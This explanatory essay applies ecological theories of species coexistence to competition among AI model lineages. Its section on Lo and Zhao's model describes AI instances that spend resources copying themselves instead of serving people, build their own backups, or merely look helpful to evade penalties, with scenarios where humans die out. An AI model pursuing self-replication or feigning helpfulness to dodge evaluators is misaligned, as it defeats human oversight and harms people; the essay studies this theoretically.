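| Attacks that also work on the other lineage | Danger to the rival | To a leader with equal defence | To a leader with 3 times the defence | To a leader with 9 times the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

If the leader's defence is three times as strong as the rival's, the rival loses the advantage of being rare once about 23% of attacks work across lineages. If the leader's defence is nine times as strong, the rival has no such advantage even when no attacks work across lineages. A leader that spends the same share of its revenue on security as its rival might spend nine times as much, but that probably wouldn't make its defence nine times as strong.

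Fast patches also favour the leader. In the virus model, blocking attacks sooner raises δ. If a developer blocks a self-copying attack after one day instead of 100, the lineage can grow 100 times as large before such an attack can sustain itself. Patching works best when the developer runs all the instances and can update them together. With an open-weight model, each operator must install the new version, so old flaws may remain in some copies for months.

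Fine-tuned models inherit their parents' faults, so a rare descendant of a popular open-weight model may be exposed to attacks aimed at its parent without having the parent's security team. An unrelated rare lineage would be safer, especially if operators of the most common lineage were slow to install patches.

Even when rarity reduces the danger, the benefit may be too small to save a weaker lineage. Suppose attacks destroy 3% of the value customers get from the leader and 1% of what they get from the rival. Customers will still prefer the leader if it is otherwise more than about 2% better.

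## Do shocks and changing conditions prevent a single winner?

A lake can hold dozens of species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae that live near its surface. They need much the same nutrients, the water keeps mixing them together, and in summer the nutrients are scarce. According to the exclusion principle, one species should displace the rest. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, suggested that conditions change before any species can do so.

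Whether shocks and changing conditions prevent a single winner depends on how quickly one species replaces another compared with how quickly conditions change. In laboratory tubes like Gause's, replacement is much faster, so one species eliminates the other. Among organisms with generations of days or weeks, such as plankton, replacement may take about as long as a change in conditions, so the advantage can pass to another species before the losing one disappears. Birds and mammals that live for several years replace each other much more slowly than the seasons change. Hutchinson thought that exclusion still happens among them, and that the winner has to cope with the full range of conditions.

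AI lineages may resemble the birds more than the plankton. In the earlier example with monthly growth rates of 10% and 5%, the faster lineage took 99 months to reach a 99% share, while leaders on OpenRouter have usually kept the lead for only a few months. At those rates, the leader changes many times before any lineage disappears, but a lineage that does worse on average can still disappear eventually. Plankton would be a closer comparison if customers switched within weeks.

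Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this answer. If species keep rising and falling in number, bad luck should eventually eliminate some of them, yet sediments from Linsley Pond show the same few diatoms living there together for long periods. Part of the explanation may be that some algae sink when the water is too still to keep them afloat, rest on the bottom and later return to the open water.

### Why change alone is not enough

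Suppose good and bad periods alternate. Lineage A multiplies by 1.5 in a good period and 0.7 in a bad one, while lineage B multiplies by 1.1 in a good period and 1.0 in a bad one. A has the higher average, 1.10 against 1.05. But growth compounds, so over two periods A grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 and B by 1.1 × 1.0 = 1.10. This is equivalent to about 1.025 per period for A and 1.049 for B. If they start equal, B has 91% of the total after 100 periods and 99% after about 200.

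Such swings lower the long-run growth rate, which is roughly the average multiplier, minus one, minus half the variance (Johnson, Godoy and Hastings, 2022, *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure*). This gives 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 for A and 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049 for B.

The swings change which lineage wins, but there is still only one winner. A's multipliers are 1.5 and 0.7 whether it has 90% of the market or 1%, so nothing helps it recover when it is rare. Ecologists have worked out two ways changing conditions can provide that help.

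### The storage effect

In 1981 Peter Chesson and Robert Warner published a model of reef fish in which adults hold territories and young fish compete for vacant ones. Two species that bred well in different years could coexist, but only if some adults survived from one year to the next.

The same model works with customers in place of territories. Suppose that in each period some customers keep the lineage they have and the rest choose again. A lineage's chance of winning a chooser is proportional to its share multiplied by its appeal. In odd periods lineage 1 has three times the appeal of lineage 2, and in even periods it has a third. If lineage 1 is rare, its number of customers changes as follows:

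| Customers who stay put | Odd period | Even period | Both periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 3.00 | × 0.33 | × 1.00 |
| 50% | × 2.00 | × 0.67 | × 1.33 |
| 80% | × 1.40 | × 0.87 | × 1.21 |
| 95% | × 1.10 | × 0.97 | × 1.06 |

The gains and losses cancel when everyone chooses again. But when some customers stay, the rare lineage loses less in a bad period than it gains in a good one, so it recovers. Lineage 2 would recover the same way if it were rare. A lineage that already has almost every customer gains almost nothing from a good period, because few customers are left to win.

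The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three conditions for the mechanism. Competitors must respond differently to the same environment. A common competitor must face its strongest competition when conditions suit it, while a rare one avoids this. Something must also limit losses in bad periods, as the loyal customers do here.

The swings also have to be large. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* notes that a refuge such as a seed bank maintains several types only if their fitness varies a great deal. In the customer example, where 80% stay put, threefold swings would let a rare lineage survive even if its appeal were permanently up to 36% lower. With 10% swings, it could survive only if its appeal were permanently lower by no more than about 0.4%.

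Johnson and colleagues work out a simple case in which the storage effect is proportional to one minus the correlation between the competitors' responses to changing conditions. A chip shortage that hurts every AI lineage equally therefore adds nothing to the storage effect.

The evidence from nature is suggestive but incomplete. *Long-Term Coexistence of Rotifer Cryptic Species* describes two species of microscopic animals, almost identical in size and shape, that share salt lakes on the Iberian Peninsula. Differences in food or habitat seem unlikely to explain their coexistence, but the lakes' salinity varies widely and unpredictably, which makes a storage effect plausible. *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* argues that experiments rarely check both whether competition changes as a species becomes rare and whether something buffers its losses.

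### Profiting from swings in a resource

The second mechanism, relative nonlinearity, can work even if no competitor favours a particular season. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* describes it as specialising on variation in a resource instead of its average level.

In the earlier R* example, a thrifty lineage displaced a fast-growing one because it could live on less of the resource. Suppose instead that the resource comes in bursts, with a level of 20 for 27.5% of the time and zero otherwise. The thrifty lineage then only just maintains its numbers. A rare fast-growing lineage grows at a rate of 0.07, because it gains more during each burst than it loses before the next.

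That alone would make the fast lineage the winner. For both to survive, each lineage, when common, must create conditions that suit the other. If the fast lineage used up the bursts until the resource settled at a steady 1.2, the thrifty lineage could grow again, at a rate of 0.13. The bursts would then have to return as the thrifty lineage became common.

Changes in the price of compute might prevent a single winner. Suppose one lineage mostly serves office workers, who leave its chips idle at night. Cheap compute at night would favour a second lineage that can run large jobs whenever there is spare capacity. As the second lineage spread, it would bid up night prices and lose its advantage. If it shrank, night prices would fall and the advantage would return. This would not work if the first lineage could take on the night jobs itself.

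In theory, the storage effect can support any number of species, and relative nonlinearity can support a number that grows with the square of the number of resources. So neither explains why a given lake has 30 species instead of 300.

### The argument over disturbance

In 1978 the ecologist Joseph Connell proposed the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which holds that tropical forests and coral reefs have the most species when storms, fires and similar shocks are neither very rare nor very frequent. His main example was a forest in Uganda, where the number of species rose as trees colonised open ground and later fell.

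In 2013 Jeremy Fox argued that ecologists should abandon the hypothesis, because the evidence for it was mixed and some of the reasoning behind it was wrong. He criticised the idea that shocks preserve species by repeatedly reducing their numbers before competition can eliminate any of them. A shock that cuts every lineage by the same proportion doesn't change how their shares develop over time, as in the earlier example with a fixed ceiling on compute.

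Sheil and Burslem (2013), in *Defining and defending Connell's intermediate disturbance hypothesis*, replied that Fox had refuted other people's ideas, not Connell's. Connell relied on a trade-off in which some species arrive first on cleared ground and others win later. Fox accepted that such a trade-off can maintain diversity, but answered that textbooks use the hypothesis's name far more loosely and that not every model of the trade-off predicts a peak at intermediate disturbance. The field evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Sheil and Burslem cite a summary that found 46% support, while *Diversity is maintained by seasonal variation in species abundance* says the hypothesis has little support, though it finds that seasonal swings maintain diversity.

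Fox seems right that disturbance alone explains too little. *The intermediate disturbance hypothesis* analyses three models that show the predicted pattern and attributes their coexistence to the storage effect and relative nonlinearity. An AI market could contain Connell's trade-off if small models were quick to install after a ban or an outage and better models replaced them later. The small models would then persist only if new openings kept appearing.

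### Releases, shortages and archived weights

A new model is usually most attractive just after its release and becomes less so when a rival releases the next one. If many customers have long contracts, this pattern resembles the alternating periods in the table. The resemblance ends if a developer pays for research out of sales, because a rare lineage's next release is then weaker and the lineage no longer does well even just after releasing it.

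Chip shortages favour lineages that need little compute, and new rules favour whichever models comply. Either could protect a rare lineage if conditions kept alternating between shortage and glut, or between strict and lax rules. A permanent rule only changes which lineage has the advantage.

Much of the change in AI runs in one direction, towards cheaper computation and better models. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, a rare competitor has no settled long-term growth rate to calculate under strong one-way change. An invasion test on this year's market would therefore reveal little about the market in five years.

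Archived weights are in some ways better than dormant seeds, since one intact copy is enough to start any number of instances. The main problem with the comparison is that a desert seed germinates when rain returns, whereas the market of 2023 is not going to return. A model from that year would face newer ones that do the same tasks better for less money.

Johnson and colleagues show that a dormant or long-lived stage is neither necessary nor sufficient for the storage effect. In their data on annual plants in a Spanish grassland, the effect did not depend on long-lived seeds, because the harm from crowding varied with the amount of water. In the reef-fish model, when both species tend to have good years together, better adult survival in the rare species weakens its storage effect. Similarly, an archived AI lineage will return to use only if someone at some point prefers running it to running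 a rival.

An old model may be needed again if a regulator bans the newer ones, a serious flaw forces a developer to withdraw one, or a laboratory has to repeat an experiment. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because many had complained. But developers could use GPT-4o throughout, so restoring it to ChatGPT was hardly a revival from storage. It would be much more surprising if an old model regained a large share of the market after years without running.

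### When every instance fails at once

A shock can also hit every instance of a lineage at once, because they share weights, chips or software. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao ask what behaviour such shocks favour, and whether people would survive alongside AIs that behave that way.

In the model, a helpful instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people and the rest to copy itself, while a selfish instance uses all of its resources to copy itself. A lineage passes on f, the share of its instances that are helpful. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. In a normal generation, a selfish instance leaves m copies and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c).

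With probability p, a shock hits everyone instead. Each instance then leaves h_A copies through the lineage's own capacity to recover, and h_H more if people restore it. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

G(f) = p ln[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]

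Suppose p = 0.05, c = 0.10, m = 2 and h_H = 1, people never make mistakes, and AI cannot recover by itself. Four lineages would then fare as follows:

| Share of helpful instances | Copies per instance, normal generation | Copies per instance, shock | Compound growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | × 1.705 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | × 1.777 |
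| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | × 1.748 |

The half-helpful lineage wins, as B did earlier, because it gives up some growth in normal times to avoid disaster. For any values of the parameters, the best share is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or the nearest limit if the result is below 0 or above 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The second subtracts what a lineage can get without being helpful, either because people restore selfish instances by mistake or because the lineage recovers by itself.

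With the numbers above, selection favours no helpfulness if people's accuracy is below about 74%, even when AI depends on them completely. It also favours none if AI's own recovery capacity reaches 53% of what people provide, even when people's accuracy is perfect. If shocks come only once in 50 generations, the accuracy threshold rises to 86% and the recovery threshold falls to 20%.

Neither condition is secure. A lineage can invest in its own backups, and selection favors only backups once they yield more recovery per unit of resources than helpfulness does. If the amount of human help is fixed, each instance can also get less of it as the AI population grows. Judging which systems deserve restoring takes effort, and people who don't make that effort may still share the benefits. Rewarding helpful instances in normal times is more robust, because full helpfulness wins whenever the extra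 reward at least makes up for the resources that helping uses.

Helpfulness can survive without being enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth by β₊ per unit of exposure to AI and selfish activity lowers it by β₋. If exposure can rise without limit, people need a helpful share above

β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

If help does twice as much good as selfishness does harm, people need more than a third of AIs to be helpful to survive. With shocks in 5% of generations, a 10% penalty and perfect accuracy, selection favours a helpful share of 40.5% when AI's own recovery capacity is a tenth of the human capacity, so people survive. If AI's capacity is three-tenths instead, the favoured share falls to 21.5%, and people eventually die out if AI can outgrow them without their help.

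In this model, an AI population with no recovery capacity can't drive people to extinction, because each shock destroys more of the AI as people become fewer. In intermediate cases, chance can determine the outcome. In 1,000 simulations that began from the same starting point and let human restoring capacity grow with the human population, people reached a path of lasting growth within ten human generations 52% of the time. Early shocks helped them by slowing the AI.

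Penalties for selfish instances work only if they are neither too light nor too heavy. In one example, where evaluators misjudge 10% of instances, selection favours genuine helpfulness if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. A heavier penalty favours instances that merely look helpful, because they always avoid it, while evaluators sometimes penalise genuinely helpful ones by mistake.

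The thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows how often a shock would wipe out every instance that people didn't restore. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them, but adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36%. The model also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, but copies of the same weights may well all do the same thing at once. In that case, no lineage could hedge by mixing behaviours, and selection would generally favour complete helpfulness or none.

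"Coexistence" in this model means that people and AI both survive, and it does not preserve a variety of AI lineages. A lineage's growth rate depends on its mixture of behaviours, not on how rare it is, so the lineage with the best mixture eventually outnumbers all others. A rare lineage would have an advantage if, for example, people restored rare lineages first.

Displacement could still take a long time. If the half-helpful lineage in the table started with 1% as many instances as the fully helpful one, it would need at least 276 generations on average to catch up, or 69 years at one generation every three months. The frequency of shocks and the cost of helping people would probably change several times before then, and a different mixture might become the best.

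## Do borders and limited access protect weaker lineages?

All three strains of *E. coli* survived on Kerr's undisturbed plates because each competed only with its neighbours. Separation can also protect a weaker competitor without a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A weaker lineage keeps a market for as long as a border completely shuts out the stronger one.

The effect of a leaky border depends on whether the stronger lineage can multiply once it is inside. Suppose its instances double every month in a new market, and the border cuts the number that initially get in from 1,000 to one. That delays the takeover by only about ten months. The border is a much bigger obstacle if the instances have to stay outside and every query has to cross it.

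### Reaching empty patches first

Even without a border, a poor competitor can survive if it reaches empty places before its rival. Alan Hastings (1980) and David Tilman (1994) developed the standard model, which divides a landscape into many patches, each with room for one competitor. For AI lineages, a patch might be an office that uses one model at a time.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of patches that the better and the weaker competitor hold. They spread from the patches they hold at rates c₁ and c₂, and each loses its patches at a rate m. The better competitor can take both empty patches and its rival's, while the weaker one can settle only empty ones:

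dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − c₁p₁p₂ − mp₂

Setting the first equation to zero gives p₁ = 1 − m/c₁. The better competitor never fills the whole landscape, because it keeps losing patches and takes time to reach new ones. When the weaker competitor is rare, it grows at the rate c₂m/c₁ − c₁, so it survives only if

c₂ > c₁²/m

It then settles at p₂ = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂.

Suppose m is 0.1 a month, c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 0.8. The better lineage fills 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50%, of the patches. The weaker one persists because c₂ is above 0.2²/0.1, or 0.4, and it fills 25%. The remaining 25% are empty at any given time.

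*Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes* (Cummings, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for coexistence when lineages lose patches at different rates. By its formula, the weaker lineage in this example would still hold 12.5% of patches if it lost them twice as fast as its rival. Lower turnover is more dangerous to the weaker lineage. If both lineages lost only 5% of their patches a month, the better one would fill 75% of all patches, leaving too few openings for the weaker one to survive.

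### Why the best competitor may disappear first

Destroying part of the landscape can reverse their fortunes. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, found that species disappear in order from the best competitor to the poorest as destruction increases. In the two-lineage example, the final shares of the original landscape are:

| Patches destroyed | Better competitor | Weaker competitor |
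|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 0% | 17.5% |

The better competitor spreads slowly, so it is the first to have too few patches within reach. The weaker one gains at first because it loses a rival.

The extinction can take a long time, which is why Tilman and colleagues call it a debt. If 60% of the patches disappeared at random, the better lineage would still hold 20% of the original landscape at first, and would take a little over eight years to fall to 1%. An AI lineage that wins wherever it is installed, but must go through a long approval process at each hospital, could be in this position if regulators closed many hospitals to all AI.

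### Do newcomers really displace established rivals?

The model assumes that the better competitor always takes over a rival's patch immediately. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, objected that a seed can't push out a grown tree. If newcomers have to wait for the occupant to die, the tradeoff between competing and spreading can't produce coexistence by itself.

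Without takeovers, the weaker competitor wins in this example. Empty patches are then the only limiting resource, and the weaker competitor, which spreads faster, has the lower R*. It can persist when only 12.5% of patches are empty, while the better competitor needs at least 50%. The weaker one therefore fills 87.5% of the landscape and excludes its rival.

*Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) reports that displacement seems to occur among sea squirts and some grassland plants but to be negligible in tropical forests. Even where better competitors produce fewer offspring, this tradeoff may be too weak to let species coexist. In *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages*, Levine and Rees (2002) built models from measurements of annual plants, whose heavier-seeded species compete better but produce fewer seeds. The measured tradeoff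 did not let the species coexist, even in a simulation with 10,000 patches. When Levine and Rees instead assumed wholly one-sided competition, any number of species could coexist, but the best competitors became the most common. In real communities of annuals, small-seeded species are usually the most common.

In 2006, Calcagno and colleagues answered Yu and Wilson with a model in which an occupied patch is partly open to takeover. *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)* (2006) notes that earlier studies seem to have considered only patches that were fully open or fully closed. In the example above, both lineages survive if the better one succeeds in at least 43% of its attempts to replace its rival. Below that, the weaker lineage excludes the better one.

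An office that uses a model through a standard interface may be able to replace the model by changing one setting. But if the office has built and tested its software around that model, a better rival may fail to displace it for years. High barriers to switching could therefore eliminate the better lineage instead of preserving both.

### Bacteria in corridors and words on a grid

Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, compared mixed and patchy surroundings. In shaken flasks, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* always displaced *E. coli*, even when it started with a tenth as many cells. The researchers also let the two species enter opposite ends of tiny landscapes of 85 patches joined by corridors. *E. coli* spread first. *P. aeruginosa* followed and reached about 80% of the population,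 then fell to about 65%, averaged over 72 landscapes.

This supports the idea that a fast spreader can survive in patches, but the recordings lasted only 48 hours. *E. coli* also did more than reach empty patches first, because it formed clumps that blocked the corridors. Both species also coexisted in unbroken strips.

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words*, Suzuki and Arita (2025) had animal names compete. They placed 80 names on a 16-by-16 grid. At each step, the names moved at random and challenged a neighbour, and the researchers used Google's language model Gemma-2 to determine which animal was stronger. The winner's name replaced the loser's. Each name also had a 5% chance per step of mutating into the name of a similar animal, generated by the model.

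In ten runs of 300 steps, one animal or a series of close relatives usually took over most of the grid. The winners included the blue whale, the Bengal tiger and the extinct shark megalodon. A single longer run, with 200 names, a 90 by 90 grid and 2,000 steps, kept more variety. The golden poison frog led for much of the run with 20–40% of the population, and a malaria parasite later reached 60%. In total, 3,704 different names appeared.

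The larger grid was about 13 times less crowded, but the extra space may not explain its variety. Suzuki and Arita also changed the population and the length of the run, and they reported no run without space. Mutation could also explain much of the variety, since at 5% per step, about ten of the 200 names would change every step on any grid. No name spread faster in exchange for being weaker, so the experiment didn't test the tradeoff in the patch model. Suzuki and Arita suspect that fixed verdicts, with the same animal winning every time, made identical names spread too quickly.

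### What counts as distance for software?

An operator can copy a model's weights to another continent almost as easily as to the next room, so the barriers that matter are legal, technical and commercial. Some protect a lineage's rivals in a particular market by keeping it away from customers there, and others weaken it in every market by restricting its access to compute.

The United States used a barrier of the first kind in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive that required a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, which opened up patches for rival lineages in the United States as well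 as abroad.

A barrier of the second kind took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or certain other places, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Earlier rules restricted shipments of the chips themselves to such companies. The bureau made the change because companies could get round those limits by using chips remotely in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

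This rule does not give Chinese lineages a protected market, and it may raise their costs at home and abroad. It could still help weaker lineages elsewhere by slowing a strong Chinese rival. Such barriers can also be short-lived. The same document formally rescinds the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced.

Other barriers differ in what a stronger lineage needs to get past them:

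| Barrier | What the stronger lineage needs |
|---|---|
| National approval rules | One approval, which may open a whole country |
| Language | Enough training data in that language |
| A secure network cut off from the internet | Permission to install its weights inside |
| A device without a connection | A version small enough to run on the device |
| An exclusive cloud contract | The contract to expire, or a deal with the same cloud provider |
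| Switching costs | An advantage that outlasts the time needed to recover them |

Language is probably one of the weaker barriers, because a general model can learn many languages at once. An offline device is a stronger barrier, because any model on it has to run within the device's own memory and processing power.

Switching costs matter most when the lead changes often. If an office spends $50,000 testing a new model and saves $2,000 a month with it, the switch pays for itself after 25 months. Leaders on OpenRouter have seldom lasted that long, so the office may reasonably stay with what it has. AI agents that can adapt and test software cheaply would lower these costs.

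### Are open-weight models better colonisers or just cheaper?

Open-weight models look like the fast spreaders in the patch model. Anyone with suitable hardware can install one on a private network or an unconnected device, whereas a closed model usually runs only where its developer permits. Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Anthropic could switch off its hosted models for everyone, but no developer can disable copies people have already downloaded. Governments might try to license the publication of weights instead. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so such a rule could face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

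This is a real tradeoff only if whatever helps a lineage spread also makes it a weaker competitor. That is partly true, since a model that fits on a phone lacks some of the abilities of one that fills several data-centre chips, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn less for research. But the link is looser than in a plant that has to divide a fixed amount of food among its seeds. A leading developer could publish its best model, or it could occupy both positions by publishing a small model and selling a large one.

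Buyers on OpenRouter may instead choose open models because they are far cheaper than comparable closed ones. Both kinds are equally easy to reach there, so choosing an open model to save money is not evidence of which kind reaches empty patches first.

Records of which models each office installs, and in what order, would help separate the explanations. If the tradeoff is real, open models should often arrive first and closed ones should later replace them, while other offices keep becoming available. If price is the reason, offices that can use either kind will keep using the open one. If open models last only on networks that closed ones can never enter, they have a separate niche and don't need to reach offices before closed models do.

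Market shares alone aren't enough to determine which lineage is the stronger competitor. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that for any shares and any assumed ranking of competitors, some set of spreading rates will produce those shares. In the earlier example, the stronger lineage held 50% and the weaker one 25%. The same shares result if the lineage with 25% is the stronger one and spreads at a rate of 0.13 while its rival spreads at 0.53.

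### If the best lineage also spreads fastest

If the two lineages in the example both spread at a rate of 0.8, the weaker one dies out. To survive, it would need a rate above 6.4, eight times its rival's. The stronger lineage can exclude the weaker one even without matching its rate. This happens once the stronger lineage's rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.28, when the weaker one still spreads nearly three times as fast.

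Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, studied how a species can escape the tradeoff with human help. Gardeners and farmers repeatedly plant some species, which therefore keep arriving in the wild no matter how few already grow there. This adds a constant h to c₁p₁ in the equations. If h is 0.1 in the two-lineage example, the better competitor's share rises from 50% to 71% and the weaker one dies out. An AI developer gets the same kind of help when a phone maker installs its model on every new device, because those installations don't depend on how many customers the developer already has.

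When there are many competitors, favouring one harms those weaker than it. Catford and colleagues searched 500 million random sets of 20 competitors and found only 250 in which all 20 could coexist. In one of these, they gave the tenth-best competitor an outside supply of newcomers. At h = 0.025, three of the ten weaker competitors died out, and at h = 0.1, seven did. The nine stronger ones were unaffected. Among the weaker competitors, those that spread at rates closest to the favoured one's suffered most.

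Most introduced species never displace native ones, and Catford and colleagues present their result as a way displacement can happen rather than a prediction that it will. They expect any resulting extinctions to take tens to hundreds of generations. Similarly, if a dominant AI lineage began to come preinstalled everywhere, its weaker rivals could stay in use for years after their decline had become inevitable.

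## Can one ancestral model split into several coexisting descendants?

One lineage can split into two even if no barrier separates its members. When many near-identical competitors use the same resource, a descendant that uses a slightly different one has fewer rivals, and this advantage can split the population. Biologists call this evolutionary branching. *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation* (Dieckmann and Doebeli, 1999) gives a condition for it.

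In their model, every individual has a trait x, such as a bird's beak size, that determines what it eats. Medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful, so the number of birds the environment can support, K(x), is highest at a middle value x₀ and falls off on either side in a bell curve of width σK. Birds with the same beak size compete most strongly, and competition weakens as the difference in beak size grows, following a second bell curve of width σC.

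Offspring differ slightly from their parents, so the population first evolves towards x₀, where there is most food. Suppose it has filled the environment there and a mutant appears at a distance d. Each resident competes with the mutant at only a fraction C(d) of full strength, so the mutant multiplies at the rate

r × [1 − C(d) × K(x₀) / K(x₀ + d)]

where r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room. Filling in the two bell curves gives

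C(d) × K(x₀) / K(x₀ + d) = exp[−(d²/2) × (1/σC² − 1/σK²)]

The mutant can grow if this is below 1, which happens exactly when σC is smaller than σK. That is, the population splits if competition falls off over a narrower range than the food supply does.

Dieckmann and Doebeli's simulations use K(x₀) = 500, σK = 1 and σC = 0.4. At a distance of 0.5 from x₀, the environment could carry 441 mutants, and the 500 residents limit them only as much as 229 mutants would. A rare mutant therefore grows at 48% of its maximum rate. If σC were 2, the residents would limit the mutant as much as 485 mutants would, which is more than the 441 the environment can carry, so the mutant would die out. With σC at 0.4, two branches, one 0.5 above x₀ and one 0.5 below, would settle at about 423 each, compared with 500 for the ancestor alone.

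Interbreeding can prevent the split. When the simulated animals mated at random, the population never divided, because parents from the two extremes kept producing offspring in the middle. It did divide when the animals evolved a preference for partners like themselves, after about 200 generations in one run.

### Three types from one cell

In 1998 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from single cells in vials with six millilitres of broth. They left some vials standing and shook others. By the third day the still vials contained several types that formed visibly different colonies, three of which were the main ones. The ancestral "smooth" type lived in the broth, and a "wrinkly" type formed a mat at the surface, where it had both oxygen and nutrients. The third, called "fuzzy", forms rafts at the surface that keep collapsing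 and sinking, according to *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, though researchers first thought it lived at the bottom.

The shaken vials, where conditions were the same throughout, contained only the smooth type. Rainey and Travisano also let ten still populations diversify for a week, then used each to start one still and one shaken population. Over the next two weeks, variety persisted in the still populations but rapidly declined in the shaken ones.

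They then ran invasion tests on every pair of types, starting with about 100 cells of the common type for each cell of the rare one. The rare type increased its share in five of the six tests, but the fuzzy type could not invade the wrinkly one. The wrinkly type's advantage fades as it becomes common because its mat grows too heavy and sinks.

### Living on another type's waste

More than one type can persist even in a shaken flask, because the bacteria can create a second resource themselves. In the long-term experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* live in well-mixed flasks on a small amount of glucose. Every morning, researchers move about 1% of each population to fresh liquid. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by September 2025 (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*).

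By generation 6,000 one population had split into types called L and S, after their large and small colonies. L grows faster on glucose, but fast-growing cells use the sugar incompletely and release acetate. S is better at surviving after the glucose runs out and at living on the acetate, an interaction biologists call cross-feeding.

An invented example shows how both types can survive. Suppose 100 units of glucose arrive each day, and eating it leaves acetate worth another 30 units, which only S can eat. L takes up glucose twice as fast as S, and both multiply in proportion to the food they get. In one day, S rises to 23% of the population if it starts at 1%, but falls to 86% if it starts at 90%. The types balance when S makes up 46%. L survives only because it takes up glucose much faster than S, and S would displace it if L were less than 1.3 times as fast.

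*Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XIII* traces the ancestry of about 200 samples from throughout the population's history and finds that S arose only once, then coexisted with L for more than 12,000 generations while both continued to adapt. Tracing ancestry was necessary because colony counts would look much the same if S had repeatedly died out and evolved again from L.

Other populations in the experiment split too. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced the DNA of all twelve every 500 generations in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* summarises their finding that nine of the populations each produced two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, Ascensao,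 Denk and colleagues (2023) found that when they isolated one of two coexisting types, it consistently split into two again.

Supplying both foods from the start seems to make the split more reliable. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes ten *E. coli* populations grown on a mixture of glucose and acetate, all of which split into two types. One grew faster on glucose, the other switched to acetate sooner, and each could invade the other when rare. Whether the first type had already evolved affected how likely the second was to appear.

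It is less clear how common such splits are. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether long experiments generally produce stable coexistence. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports no lasting branches in several kinds of bacteria after about 3,000 generations, but notes that branches in Lenski's populations took about 16,000 generations on average to appear.

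An AI lineage can also create work for another. For example, a model that writes large amounts of code creates demand for testing and repairs. But L leaves the acetate to S because L is bad at using acetate, while a lineage that writes code may be just as good at testing it. Without such a weakness, the leading lineage can also take the new work.

### Programs with nine resources

Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program's location in the environment made no difference. Programs gained energy, and so reproduced faster, by performing any of nine logical operations. Each operation drew on its own resource, which yielded less energy as more programs used it.

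Every run started from an ancestor that could perform none of the operations and lived on a small basic supply of energy. Chow and colleagues kept the population at 3,000 and varied the resource inflow over a very wide range, with 25 runs at each level. When resources were very scarce, no operation returned as much energy as it took to perform, and the programs kept living on the basic supply. At intermediate levels, a single ancestor produced up to six species. In one community of six, one species used a single resource and another used five, but each species was the heaviest user of at least one resource. When Chow and colleagues switched off mutation, the community was stable and species could recover from low numbers.

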